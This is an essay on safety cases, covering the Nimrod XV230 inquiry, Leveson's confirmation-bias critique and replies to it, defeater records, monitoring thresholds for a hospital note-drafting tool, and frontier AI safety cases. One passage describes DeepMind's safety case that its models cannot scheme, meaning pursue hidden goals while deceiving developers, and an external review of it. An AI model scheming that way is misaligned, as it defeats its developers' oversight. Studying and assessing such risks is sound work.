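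Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the inquiry's executive summary, which describes failures by all three organisations responsible for the aircraft's safety case. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer how much remained unfinished. The fire hazard from a hot pipe was both open and unclassified. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft later rated that hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Many of those involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft which had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway".

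Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed. He also complains that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. The same is true of most attestations of AI governance. But he calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended making them shorter, renaming them "risk cases" and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. At the hospital, those people would be the doctors and the staff who handle complaints about wrong notes.

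### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is the problem. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe" and that people who set out to prove safety will notice the evidence that supports it, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She concludes that regulators shouldn't certify a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) likewise reports research suggesting that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

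This could happen at the hospital. Managers may have announced the tool, and doctors may already like it, before anyone writes the case. A committee in that position could describe the 300 interpreted drafts as "no severe errors found" and investigate no further.

However, Leveson overstates what the Nimrod accident shows. She writes that the investigation mainly blamed the accident on the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave blamed design flaws, budget cuts and the people who produced this case, and he recommended keeping the method. Leveson also claims in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He points out that she gives no source and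 that published North Sea data don't support the claim.

Wilkinson proposes rigorous challenge by a regulator to counter confirmation bias. The Nimrod's case had an independent adviser on paper, so appointing a challenger isn't enough unless they do the work. Kroll and colleagues note that, in experiments, assigned devil's advocates have limited effect when their dissent isn't authentic. In their view, a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Outsiders also need explanations that insiders don't, but according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), people who write assurance cases may assume that reviewers know as much about the system as they do.

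There is some evidence that challenging a safety case exposes problems in it. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports substantial new concerns that affected the scope of the case and its use for decisions. The outside reviewers needed only the published case to find them, although reviewers inside a company could presumably check more of the evidence.

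Another reply is to require authors to record defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each one's rationale, its assumptions and how badly it could damage the argument. The record matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can then see why. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts known examples into seven broad categories that could prompt a team to think of more, though the taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments. But bias can also affect which defeaters people list. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) warns that a case full of defeaters may inspire more confidence than it deserves. For example, twenty easily answered objections could distract a board from the interpreted consultations.

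The hospital can also keep testing the case against what happens in use. The Nimrod's operators had a warning in 2004, when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call". For the note-drafting tool, the hospital could suspend its top claim whenever the monthly review of 250 drafts finds three or more severe errors. At the measured rate of 0.2 per cent, this would cause a false alarm about once in six years. If the rate rose tenfold, there would be an 88 per cent chance of an alarm in the first month. A rise to 1 per cent would also make the top claim false, but the chance of an alarm in any given month would be only 46 per cent, so the hospital should also check the running total.

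None of these replies removes confirmation bias, but a framework claim such as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is open to the same bias and gives a critic less to dispute, because it contains no figure. A doctor who reads the hospital's case can point to the 18 per cent and say that colleagues miss more than that.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

The frontier model developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind also mention safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

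Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that this work departs from established practice. In the cyberattack template, for instance, one claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. They say AI safety cases tend to justify releasing a finished model. An aircraft's safety, by contrast, comes from engineering decisions made throughout its development rather than from successful test flights.

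This is a fair criticism of the developers, who could start writing the case before they train the model. It applies less to the hospital, which can't redesign the tool but can change how doctors use it. A case for a language model will probably also have to rely more on test results than a case for an aircraft, because engineers can't yet predict a model's mistakes from its design.

The hospital's vendor may have bought its language model from one of these developers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that frontier developers don't provide a safety case for the model that customers could include in their own. For now, the vendor and the hospital have to treat the model as a component they can test but can't see inside.

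Barrett and colleagues also note that a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Now a team in a hurry can have AI generate a coherent case that nobody on the team understands. The researchers propose that whoever makes the decision should have to explain the case, make predictions from it, challenge it, and state what they don't understand. The researchers have devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

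### Whether cases improve decisions

No published study appears to have compared decisions made with an assurance case with those made without one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the method's value "poor", although all three work on safety cases. They found mostly literature reviews, interviews and accounts of successful projects that amount to detailed anecdotes. Some critics think the same effort would do more good if it went into following strict, detailed standards for each industry.

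The interviews are mildly encouraging. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for the British safety regulator, which found good support for the view that safety case rules had improved how offshore companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But views on the effect on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. In the 2024 study of practitioners, 9 of the 19 participants had used checklists to judge a case, often just to see whether it covered the expected topics. Only 5 described going through the reasoning step by step. A reviewer with a checklist could accept the hospital's case because it mentions interpreters, without noticing that there is too little evidence about them.

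Habli and colleagues explain that better evidence is scarce because few assurance cases are public and no company wants to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. A smaller experiment could avoid both problems by studying decisions instead of accidents. Researchers could give hospital committees the same information about an invented tool with one serious hidden flaw. Half the committees would receive it as an ordinary report, and half as an assurance case with its defeaters listed. If 50 per cent of committees found the flaw with the report and 80 per cent found it with the assurance case, about 40 committees in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.
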